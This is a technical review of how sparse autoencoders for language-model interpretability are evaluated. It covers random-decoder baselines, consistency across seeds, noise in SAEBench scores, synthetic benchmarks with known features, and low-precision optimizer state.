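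The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. Its headline figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained autoencoders on probing but gets only 0.554 on RAVEL, where an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder matches them on RAVEL, but its single-latent probing accuracy is hardly better than the 0.65 that SAEBench found for raw coordinates of the activation. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The remaining comparisons are only weak evidence that the versions are equal, because each version was trained with just three seeds.

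Another reason for some of the ties on RAVEL is that the test apparently detected almost nothing at two of the layers, so it couldn't have separated good dictionaries from bad ones there. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones.

Autointerp and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and neither test uses the decoder. Freezing the decoder therefore leaves the part being tested, the encoder, free to learn. The frozen encoder is the fairer null test for these two measures, and it did noticeably worse on both.

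The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that a column has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to an arbitrary true feature, but 0.6 may be enough to copy a concept from one token to another. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction, and the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681.

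With five latents, the best baseline still came within 3 to 8% of the trained autoencoder on probing. The researchers use this to answer the possible defence that autoencoders learn useful groups of latents even if single latents are unreliable. At layer 12, though, the gap for BatchTopK grew from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five, so learning does seem to help more when latents are used together. The researchers present the result as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

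Even on this weaker reading, autointerp is a poor quality measure for claims about compute. None of the baselines saved compute, since each trained on the full 500 million tokens and took about 12 hours on one GPU. But if someone proposed the soft-frozen decoder as a way to save compute, the autointerp score would fall by only 0.02. Any saving would then seem to involve almost no loss of quality, although the unexplained share of the variance would rise by about 45%, from 0.148 to 0.215. More generally, if a score barely falls when training is removed, the method that trains least will look the most efficient.

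The paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each measure. This would add about 36 GPU-hours to a 12-hour run. For autointerp, the gap would also leave very little room to tell designs apart, because at 0.02 it is barely larger than the 0.016 that Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between two single runs.

### Do two runs find the same latents?

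A random dictionary can't pass a repeatability test, in which the researcher trains the same autoencoder twice with different random starting weights, called seeds, and counts how many latents appear in both runs. Two soft-frozen decoders would also fail. Even if both runs added the same learned direction to a pair of columns, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.4, because most of each column would still be its own random start.

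The best-known results come from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two autoencoders one to one so that total similarity was as high as possible, first using the encoder directions and then the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller pair on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 8 billion training tokens. When they trained nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

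Unshared latents often have good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the latent's closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents scored higher on average, but autointerp can't replace a repeatability test.

Judging autoencoders by repeatability also changes which designs look good. TopK autoencoders were less consistent across seeds than ReLU and Gated ones trained with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity, although TopK does better than ReLU on reconstruction and downstream loss. Wider autoencoders and those with more active latents were also less consistent, while longer training improved consistency.

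Reconstruction error can't settle which set of latents an autoencoder learns, as a small proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one direction $v$. An autoencoder with two active latents can rebuild it from

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_+ + d_- = 2\cos\theta\, v$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. A second autoencoder can use a different direction, $u'$, perpendicular to both. Both have zero error and the same L0, but the similarity between their latents is only $\cos^2\theta$, or about 0.03 when $\theta$ is 80 degrees. Neither autoencoder contains $v$ itself.

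Similar failures occur in training on synthetic data. In the synthetic experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, all four designs explained about the same share of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7 to 9%. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 runs with almost no reconstruction error that matched 0.42% of the true features between them. But those autoencoders used at least ten times as many active latents as the true code, so a comparison at fixed L0 would have revealed the problem.

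*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates, for each latent, the probability that a similar one appears in a run with a new seed, and finds that stable features carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction. A figure like 30% therefore overstates the disagreement between seeds for someone choosing a training method who mainly cares about the latents that matter most to the model's output. It's more relevant for someone who wants to treat individual rare latents as discoveries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that papers should report consistency between runs as standard. Measuring consistency at least doubles the training compute needed to evaluate a method.

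### Stopping when reconstruction levels off

Many claims of efficient training rely on ending training once reconstruction error has nearly stopped falling. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that reconstruction can look converged while the similarity between two runs' decoders is still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. This happened in runs with limited compute and stored activations, and longer training increased the similarity.

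In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports that reconstruction for a small transformer trained on arithmetic levelled off by epoch 20 (20 passes over the data). The average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in a second run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. Random dictionaries of that size score about 0.30, because with many latents to choose from, some neighbour is always fairly close.

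| Measure | Early result | Later result | Verdict on stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, Gemma-2-2B) | 0.80 after 5% of training | 0.86 at the end | Saves 95% of training for a modest loss |
| Autointerp (ReLU, Gemma-2-2B) | 0.703 with 5 million activations | 0.712 with 500 million | Saves 99% of the data for nothing measurable |
| Latents matching a 500-million-activation run (BatchTopK, Gemma-2-2B) | 2% with 5 million | 29% with 50 million | Loses nearly all the matches |
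| Decoder agreement between seeds (small transformer) | About chance at epoch 20 | 0.73 after 1,000 epochs | Leaves directions no more repeatable than random ones |

Someone who judges by reconstruction would stop Liu's experiment at epoch 20 and claim a fiftyfold saving in autoencoder compute. But those 20 epochs would be wasted if the same latents need to appear again, because a second run wouldn't reproduce the dictionary.

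The two middle rows come from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* and need some caution. The ReLU autoencoder had about 1,300 active latents per token, far more than most people would accept. The matching figures compare smaller runs with one large run, not independent seeds with each other. In two of the three pairs of matched latents that the paper prints, both latents have the same index number (2782 in one pair). This would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Agreement between independent seeds could therefore be lower still.

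The same study tested farthest-point sampling, a way of choosing data that did well only on autointerp. The method keeps activations that are far from those already chosen. It beat random sampling on autointerp in 79% of matched comparisons but made reconstruction worse. It also favours unusually long activations, and those it kept in the smallest Gemma sample were on average 29% longer than normal.

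Agreement between seeds can mislead too. Liu found that resampling dead latents raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the level without resampling. A researcher who measured only at epoch 10 would have credited resampling with a large gain that didn't last.

### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* offers a way to improve repeatability with almost no extra compute. In an ordinary autoencoder, a latent's encoder row and decoder column can point in quite different directions. The method forces their dot product to equal 1. If $w_i$ is the decoder column and $A_i$ is a freely trained vector, the encoder row is

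$$e_i = A_i + \frac{1 - A_i \cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}\, w_i$$

This leaves less room for different runs to learn different dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, aligned TopK autoencoders were more consistent across seeds than standard ones throughout training, and the gap widened over time. The method also improved reconstruction and left almost no dead latents. An alternative method trains two autoencoders side by side and penalizes differences between them, which doubles the training compute.

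The claim that the correction adds no overhead seems about right. It happens once per batch instead of once per token, so with batches of 2,048 it adds less than 1% to the encoder's arithmetic. But it also has to read and rewrite the whole encoder matrix at every step, which could take more time than the FLOP count suggests. The paper doesn't give separate running times for the two methods.

The evidence for better repeatability is more limited. It comes from a plot for one layer of one model, with no random baseline, and the main runs used only 50 million tokens. Agreement is normally still rising at that point, so aligned training might eventually produce more repeatable latents or only reach the same level sooner. Either would make training more efficient if repeatability is the quality measure.

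Reviving dead latents could also account for part of the gain. If 20% of latents are dead and have a similarity of 0.1 to their nearest neighbours, while live ones average 0.7, the overall average is 0.58. It would rise to 0.70 if the dead latents became as repeatable as the rest, even if the live ones didn't improve. Reporting agreement for live latents only would separate the two effects.

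## How small a difference the benchmarks can detect

Most training tricks change a benchmark score by a few hundredths at most. A gain that small is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation between repeated measurements. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench that measured this variation and checked whether the scores track autoencoder quality. The audit covers sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, autointerp and a newer probing test called sae-probes. It leaves out absorption, which tests for one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

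Sae-probes works like SAEBench's older probing test, but it uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected instead of 35 tasks drawn from five kinds of text. It also uses cross-validation to tune each classifier's penalty on large weights.

### One autoencoder, scored five times

Chanin took a public Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran every evaluation on it five times with different random seeds. The seed affects choices such as which 1,000 latents are sampled for autointerp. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any difference between an evaluation's five scores is noise.

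| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Older sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Older sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
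| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when a researcher evaluates two autoencoders once each. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Chanin had only an estimate of $\sigma$, the value $s$ from five runs, and so used the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom:

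$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two equally good autoencoders would differ by more than the threshold only about 5% of the time. The thresholds are rough because the true $\sigma$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. For older sparse probing with one latent, a threshold based on the true $\sigma$ could be as low as 0.015 or as high as 0.07.

Averaging over $S$ evaluations of each autoencoder lowers the threshold:

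$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives about $2.3\,s$ for three evaluations and $1.5\,s$ for five. (The audit prints 1.6 and 1.0, which leave out the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.)

On TPP with 10 latents, the average score was 0.025 and the threshold was 0.039, so even an autoencoder that scored zero would not be reliably worse than this one. RAVEL's overall score is much less noisy. Its two halves each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001. The errors in the two halves must almost cancel, probably because copying more latents changes the intended attribute more often but also disturbs the others more often.

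Karvonen and colleagues list deterministic, reproducible scores among the requirements for SAEBench. Fixing the random seed meets this requirement, but it doesn't remove the random error from a score. It only makes that error the same for everyone who runs the benchmark.

The noise matters even more when someone converts a score into saved compute. Suppose that doubling the baseline's compute raises probing accuracy by 0.005 on either probing test (an invented figure). With one latent, the minimum reliable difference is 0.004 on sae-probes, which corresponds to $2^{0.004/0.005} \approx 1.7$ times the compute, and 0.035 on the older test, which corresponds to $2^{0.035/0.005} = 128$ times. A trick that cut compute by a factor of ten would gain about 0.017 in accuracy at equal compute, which sae-probes would detect and the older test would usually miss.

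All these thresholds cover evaluation noise only. A claim about a method also has to allow for differences between training runs. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs, the threshold grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + \sigma_{\text{train}}^2/\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ twice as large as $\sigma$, a gap has to be 2.2 times the size given in the table.

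### Scores during training

Chanin next trained four deliberately different autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on 1.5 billion tokens. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, and each design had one version with 50 active latents and one with 100. The audit scored them 27 times during training.

For all four autoencoders, SCR and TPP with 500 latents switched off fell as training continued. SCR also fell at the usual setting of 10 latents for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the whole run, both declines are larger than the evaluation noise. Someone who used SCR as the quality measure would conclude that shorter training produces a better autoencoder.

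Chanin goes too far in saying this implies that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The fitted slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, and a control autoencoder with random weights scored almost exactly zero on both tests at 10 latents. A falling score could also be accurate, because broad latents may split or get absorbed as training continues, which would make concepts harder to remove. The Matryoshka autoencoder with 50 active latents, whose design discourages absorption, showed no fall in SCR at 10 or 20 latents. The training curves can't show whether SCR is wrong or the autoencoders are getting worse, which is one reason to test the scores on data with known features.

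To compare how well the measures separate autoencoders, Chanin divided the spread between the four autoencoders' average scores by the typical jitter from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between autoencoders are no larger than the jitter.

The audit also includes a harder test, comparing four Matryoshka autoencoders that differ only in $n$, the number (from 1 to 4) of nested dictionary sizes drawn at random at each training step. Chanin trained each version with three seeds on 300 million tokens, then split the variance of each score into parts due to the version, the training seed and the checkpoint.

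| Measure | Signal-to-jitter ratio, different designs | Share of variance due to the version, similar designs |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 14.2 | 39% |
| KL divergence | 10.4 | 12% |
| Sae-probes, one latent | 5.4–6.6 | 27% |
| Older sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 | 5% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 3.5–3.9 | 9% |
| RAVEL | 2.6 | 25% |
| Autointerp | 1.8 | 16% |

The ranges cover several settings of the same test. With pure noise, the share in the last column would exceed 10% about once in fifty tries and 20% less than once in a thousand. Real improvement during training counts towards the checkpoint part, so the share is lower for measures that improve steadily, such as MSE.

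No other kind of measure separates the autoencoders as cleanly as MSE does. Some of its lead in the first column is trivial, because two of the four autoencoders had twice as many active latents as the others, which lowers the error almost automatically. But MSE also ranked the four similar versions in the same order with every seed. On older sparse probing with one latent, 71% of the variance came from the training seed, and each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Nine of the 34 scores had a different winner for each seed. That many would be unsurprising even if every winner were random, so the variance shares are better evidence than this count.

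How well the measures agree depends on how different the autoencoders are. Chanin used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the autoencoders in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average was 0.44 for the four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Older sparse probing with one latent even had a negative correlation, −0.4, with the same test using ten latents. Any single correlation is very imprecise with only four autoencoders. Still, the averages suggest that the choice of measure matters most when comparing small variants of one method, as most papers on training tricks do.

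For example, among the similar versions, $n = 1$ had the best MSE with all three seeds, but $n = 2$ had the best five-latent sae-probes score with all three. More seeds would not resolve this disagreement, because each result is consistent across seeds and the two metrics measure different things.

### Data with known features

A score can be repeatable and still have nothing to do with whether the latents match the language model's real features. Nobody knows those features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from features that they chose themselves. Each activation is a sum

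$$x = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

where the $d_i$ are 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $c_i$ is zero unless feature $i$ is active. About 34 features are active at a time. To make the data more realistic, some features are much more common than others, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "corgi" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent never occur together. The remaining features have no place in a tree, and weak random correlations link the features' activity.

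The standard autoencoder for this test has only 4,096 latents, because real autoencoders presumably also have fewer latents than their language model has features. Two scores measure how well it recovers the truth. One pairs latents with features one to one and averages how closely their directions match:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. The other, F1, combines precision and recall to measure whether each latent fires exactly when its best-matching feature is active.

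For the audit, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these data, one for each combination of five designs and seven values of L0, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. He also built a perfect oracle, whose decoder directions are the 4,096 most common features and whose encoder returns their true values. Its MCC and F1 are both 1. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's score and MCC across the 35 trained autoencoders.

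| Test | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for a combination of features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores track the ground truth reasonably well, but near the top of their range they don't separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, accuracy at detecting a single feature was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

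TPP did not correlate with MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. It correlated better with more latents, but the correlation was even stronger in a control version whose features were too rare for the autoencoders to be expected to learn. TPP therefore seems to depend on something other than how cleanly the latents capture their own features.

SCR with 500 latents tends to give better dictionaries lower scores, and even with 10 latents it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. The audit doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the oracle holds each feature in a single latent, so switching off 10 latents to remove one concept also removes several others that the classifier needs. A worse dictionary would lose less because it spreads the concept over more latents.

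Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP. The case is strong for TPP and for SCR with many latents, but weaker for SCR with few latents, where the correlation of 0.65 is close to that of sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues emphasized results with 20 latents, where SCR's correlation with MCC was still positive. On three variations of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation at 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders. Still, a test that can penalize a perfect dictionary is a poor basis for claiming that two training methods reach the same quality.

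### LoRA's gains again

These results affect how to interpret some earlier benchmark gains. Chen and colleagues reported that adapting the language model around an autoencoder raised single-latent probing accuracy from 0.732 to 0.760. They evaluated each model once, with the older probing test. The thresholds below come from two public Gemma Scope autoencoders, with about 65,000 and 16,000 latents, at the same layer of the same language model. Those in the second column come from applying the audit's formula to its published standard deviations.

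| Measure | Change with LoRA | Threshold, 65,000 latents | Threshold, 16,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | +0.028 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, two latents | +0.001 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 100 latents | +0.126 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 50 latents | +0.056 | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.040 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Autointerp | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

The probing gain is below one threshold and above the other. The second threshold is probably more relevant because Chen and colleagues' autoencoder has 18,432 latents, although that autoencoder uses TopK and both of Google's use JumpReLU. The gain also exceeds the thresholds calculated the same way for autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, which are about 0.024 and 0.012. If both evaluations used the same seed, some of the noise would also cancel. The gain is therefore more likely real than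 not, but it is confined to one latent. Repeating the evaluation a few times would have settled whether the gain is real, using very little compute.

The gain of 0.126 in SCR with 100 latents is well outside the noise, so the change is probably real. But it's weak evidence that anything improved, because on synthetic data the score at that setting had a slightly negative correlation with MCC.

The TPP gains could be due to chance, even though they appeared at all seven settings and looked more convincing than the SCR result. The seven scores share the same probes and data, so they could all rise together by chance, and several of the individual gains are within the noise.

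### Matryoshka's wins without SCR and TPP

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka wins on three of SAEBench's six remaining measures, down from five of eight. The three are absorption, RAVEL and, less certainly, sparse probing. The audit didn't measure the noise in absorption scores, but that noise would have to be enormous to produce the roughly tenfold difference that Bussmann and colleagues found.

Synthetic data also support the Matryoshka design. It had the best MCC and F1 of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, although it explained less of the variance. The highest F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. However, the synthetic data contain trees of features, which favour Matryoshka training because it is meant for that structure. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka autoencoders over other designs on models trained to play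 chess and Othello, where the state of the board provides known features.

Some details of the Matryoshka recipe have less support than the overall design. Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed dictionary sizes over randomly drawn ones partly because random sizes gave slightly worse SCR and sparse probing results. They also used SCR and absorption results to choose equal weights and five dictionaries, but small differences in SCR add little to the support from absorption.

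### Precise measures and useful ones

MSE is the most precise measure in the audit but the least connected to finding meaningful latents. The synthetic data show how misleading it can be. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, making their directions overlap more, these autoencoders explained even more of the variance but matched the true features less well. The spread across five seeds was mostly too small to see on the plots, and averaging over more seeds would only have increased confidence in the wrong choice.

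Sae-probes is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't detect damage to the decoder. As a check, Chanin shuffled a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents, which ruins the reconstruction and makes every edit add the wrong direction. Sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and autointerp at 0.790, since neither uses the decoder, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A comparison therefore also needs RAVEL or a reconstruction measure, to catch a training shortcut that damages only the decoder.

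Probing can also exaggerate savings when the baseline's score has stopped rising. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces BeFOND, a method that has no encoder and finds the active latents by repeated updates. With about 524,000 latents, BeFOND matched Google's JumpReLU autoencoders on the probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues after about 6 million training tokens. Google's were trained on 8 billion, more than 1,000 times as many. But that ratio counts the baseline's full training run, and the real saving in tokens would be much smaller if the JumpReLU autoencoders had reached nearly the same probing score much earlier. The ratio also excludes the extra arithmetic of the repeated updates. BeFOND did better than the baselines on RAVEL as well, so the improvement in quality is more convincing than the size of the saving.

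### What a comparison should report

The audit's evidence is uneven. Its training curves come from a single language model, with one seed for each of the four designs, and the 300-million-token runs may not have converged. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test either against known features. Every feature in the synthetic data is a linear direction, which may not be true of real models. Chanin also helped create both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so it would be useful to check the scores on someone else's synthetic data.

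Even so, the noise is large enough that a paper on training efficiency should report repeated evaluations and several training seeds for each method. Repeating the evaluation on one autoencoder gives the threshold for that autoencoder. This is better than borrowing Chanin's threshold, because the standard deviations vary by about a factor of two between autoencoders. Training with several seeds shows whether a gain came from the method or from chance. At the audit's speed of about three GPU-hours for 300 million tokens, training two methods with three seeds each takes 18 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for one seed each. Sae-probes adds only 5 to 15 minutes per autoencoder once the activations are stored.

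Karvonen and colleagues recommend training at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, partly to guard against noise. This can replace some of the repeated runs, because a method that wins at every L0 is unlikely to be winning by luck. Researchers should also choose their measures and settings before looking at the results. With 34 scores and a 5% error rate, we should expect one or two scores to show a seemingly reliable difference even between two equally good methods.

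## Low-precision training judged by average and by rare inputs

Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces the memory and time each training step takes but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much worse the autoencoder gets. In the undated Goodfire write-up mentioned earlier, chanind-goodfire measured this in several ways. Probing scores barely changed, but the reconstruction error on one unusual class of tokens rose more than twentyfold.

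### What the experiment changed

Low-precision training uses fewer bits for the weights, the matrix products or the optimizer state. The optimizer state is Adam's two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. At full precision (fp32, or 32 bits per number), the two averages together take 8 bytes per weight (*Rounding in Preconditioner Space*, 2026), twice as much as the weight itself. The lower-precision formats in the experiment were bf16 (16 bits per number), fp8 and int8 (8 bits), and int4 (4 bits).

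chanind-goodfire tried eleven combinations of these settings at one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The autoencoders used BatchTopK, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100, and trained on 500 million tokens. The probing comparison used three seeds per combination. (The write-up counts 72 autoencoders, but eleven combinations, two models and three seeds make 66.)

At 262,144 latents, full-precision training used 49.6 GiB of GPU memory and took 0.179 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. Training with bf16 weights and int8 optimizer state used 22.5 GiB and took 0.127 seconds, or 45% of the memory at 1.41 times the speed. A run of 500 million tokens would take about 4.3 hours instead of 6.1. These timings seem to exclude the language model, so the speed-up for a complete run is probably a little smaller.

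The 8-bit optimizer state provides only about a quarter of that memory saving. An autoencoder of this width has 1.2 billion weights, so Adam's averages shrink from 9 GiB to about 2.3 GiB. The other 20 GiB of savings comes from keeping weights, gradients and intermediate results in 16 bits. A programming mistake can easily cancel this larger saving. In Goodfire's first attempt, all eleven combinations ran out of memory at the same width because a few small 32-bit quantities forced the largest array in the computation into 32 bits too.

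### What the benchmarks detect

The probing comparison used the 113 tasks in sae-probes, the test that Chanin found most reliable. Scores are in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 8-bit optimizer state lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen. Scores from full-precision runs that differed only in their seed spanned a range of 0.0056 on Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen, so neither loss can be distinguished from the effect of changing the seed.

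The 4-bit state lowered the scores by 0.0055 and 0.0082. chanind-goodfire counts this as real damage because the drop was consistent across the tasks. But on Gemma the drop is also just inside the range between seeds, so 4-bit state would pass by the same rule as 8-bit state. The drop on Qwen is more convincing evidence of damage because it is twice the range between seeds.

chanind-goodfire ran RAVEL only on Gemma, and the results showed no clear harm from 8-bit state. Edits changed the intended attribute slightly less often (by 0.013) and left other attributes unchanged more often (by 0.036), so the average of the two scores rose by 0.012. The 0.036 increase was statistically significant in one test but not in another. Autointerp scores for eight autoencoders ranged from 0.860 to 0.889, which is about the variation expected from sampling 200 latents per autoencoder.

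Matryoshka autoencoders showed a significant probing loss of 0.0061 with 8-bit state. Results varied much less across their three full-precision seeds than across those of the ordinary design, so a small effect was detectable. But three runs give a poor estimate of noise, and the low variation could be partly luck.

Reconstruction error on ordinary tokens shows a cost that probing mostly misses. Variance explained fell from 81.5% with full precision to 80.6% with 8-bit state, while two runs of an identical configuration differed by only about 0.01 points. chanind-goodfire calls the difference very slight. On the GPT-4 curve used earlier, however, full-precision training would reach the 8-bit autoencoder's error with about a third of the compute:

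$$\left(\frac{0.185-0.09}{0.194-0.09}\right)^{1/0.084} \approx 0.34$$

That curve comes from a different model, so the factor is a rough estimate, but a penalty of this size would outweigh a 1.41-fold speed-up. 8-bit state would be the better choice if quality is judged by probing, but if it is judged by reconstruction, 8-bit state would be worth using only when memory would otherwise run out.

### Error on tokens left out of training

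Language models often produce extremely large activations on tokens at the start of a sequence. At the layers in this experiment, these activations were 13.7 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma and 54.8 times as long in Qwen. chanind-goodfire left them out of training and then measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed them. The table gives the error on Gemma as a multiple of the full-precision autoencoder's error on the same tokens. It also gives memory and time for a much wider autoencoder, with 1,048,576 latents.

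| Weights | Optimizer state | Error on sequence-start tokens | Memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | 1.00 | does not fit | – |
| bf16 | bf16 | 1.22 (one run) | 54.4 GiB | 0.801 |
| bf16 | int8, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.5 GiB | 0.815 |
| bf16 | int8 | 23.5 | 45.5 GiB | 0.802 |
| bf16 | int4 | 24.4 | 77.3 GiB | 0.987 |
| bf16 | fp8 | 65.7 | 45.5 GiB | 0.761 |

Using fp8 for the matrix products did almost no harm by itself, with errors between 0.98 and 1.05 in single runs. It also saved no time at this width. With int8 state, a step took 0.843 seconds with fp8 products and 0.802 seconds without them. The 4-bit state needs more memory than the 8-bit state because the software expands both of Adam's averages to 32 bits at the same time during every update.

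The 16-bit state looks like the better choice for most users. It runs as fast as plain 8-bit state and raises the error by 22% instead of 23-fold, though it needs about 9 GiB more memory at a million latents. chanind-goodfire credits 8-bit state with making it possible to train a million latents on one GPU, but that run used only 56.5 GiB out of 79, including Gemma, so 16-bit state should have fitted too. The run also recomputed intermediate results in chunks, which halves the memory and makes each step 1.3 to 1.4 times slower. It lasted only 200 steps, which is enough to show that such an autoencoder can train but not whether it would be any good.

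The 23.5-fold increase in error at the sequence start raises the average error by only 6%, because each 1,024-token training passage has only one sequence start. The full-precision autoencoder's error there was about 2.8 times its ordinary error, so the increase brings it to about 65 times the ordinary error. A probe that reads latents from later tokens wouldn't detect the increase.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't cause the damage. All eleven combinations had between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error on another class of tokens left out of training, whose activations are smaller than usual. With 8-bit state, the error rose 27-fold on special tokens later in Gemma's text and 5.6-fold on Qwen's sequence starts. Large activations therefore seem necessary for the failure, but their size doesn't predict how bad it is. Among the large activations, Qwen's are the largest but had the smallest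 increase in error.

### How rounding loses small changes

At each step, Adam updates its running average of the squared gradient:

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\,g^2$$

The experiment used $\beta = 0.999$, so each step moves $v$ only a thousandth of the way towards the new value. *Pushing the Limits of Low-Bit Optimizers* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low precision can erase such small changes. Suppose 8 bits provide 256 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. The gap between levels is about 0.004, but $v$ can move by at most 0.001 in a step. Rounding to the nearest level therefore returns $v$ to where it started, however different the new gradient is. Practical 8-bit optimizers reduce the problem by scaling small blocks of values separately.

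Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random. A value $x$ between levels $l$ and $u$ rounds up with probability

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{x-l}{u-l}$$

so a value a quarter of the way to the next level rounds up a quarter of the time, and small changes survive on average. In Goodfire's experiment, it cut the sequence-start error from 23.5 times the full-precision error to 2.1 times. It needed no extra memory and added 0.0125 seconds per step at a million latents, about 1.6%. For Matryoshka autoencoders, 8-bit state raised the error 43-fold, and stochastic rounding removed 99% of the increase.

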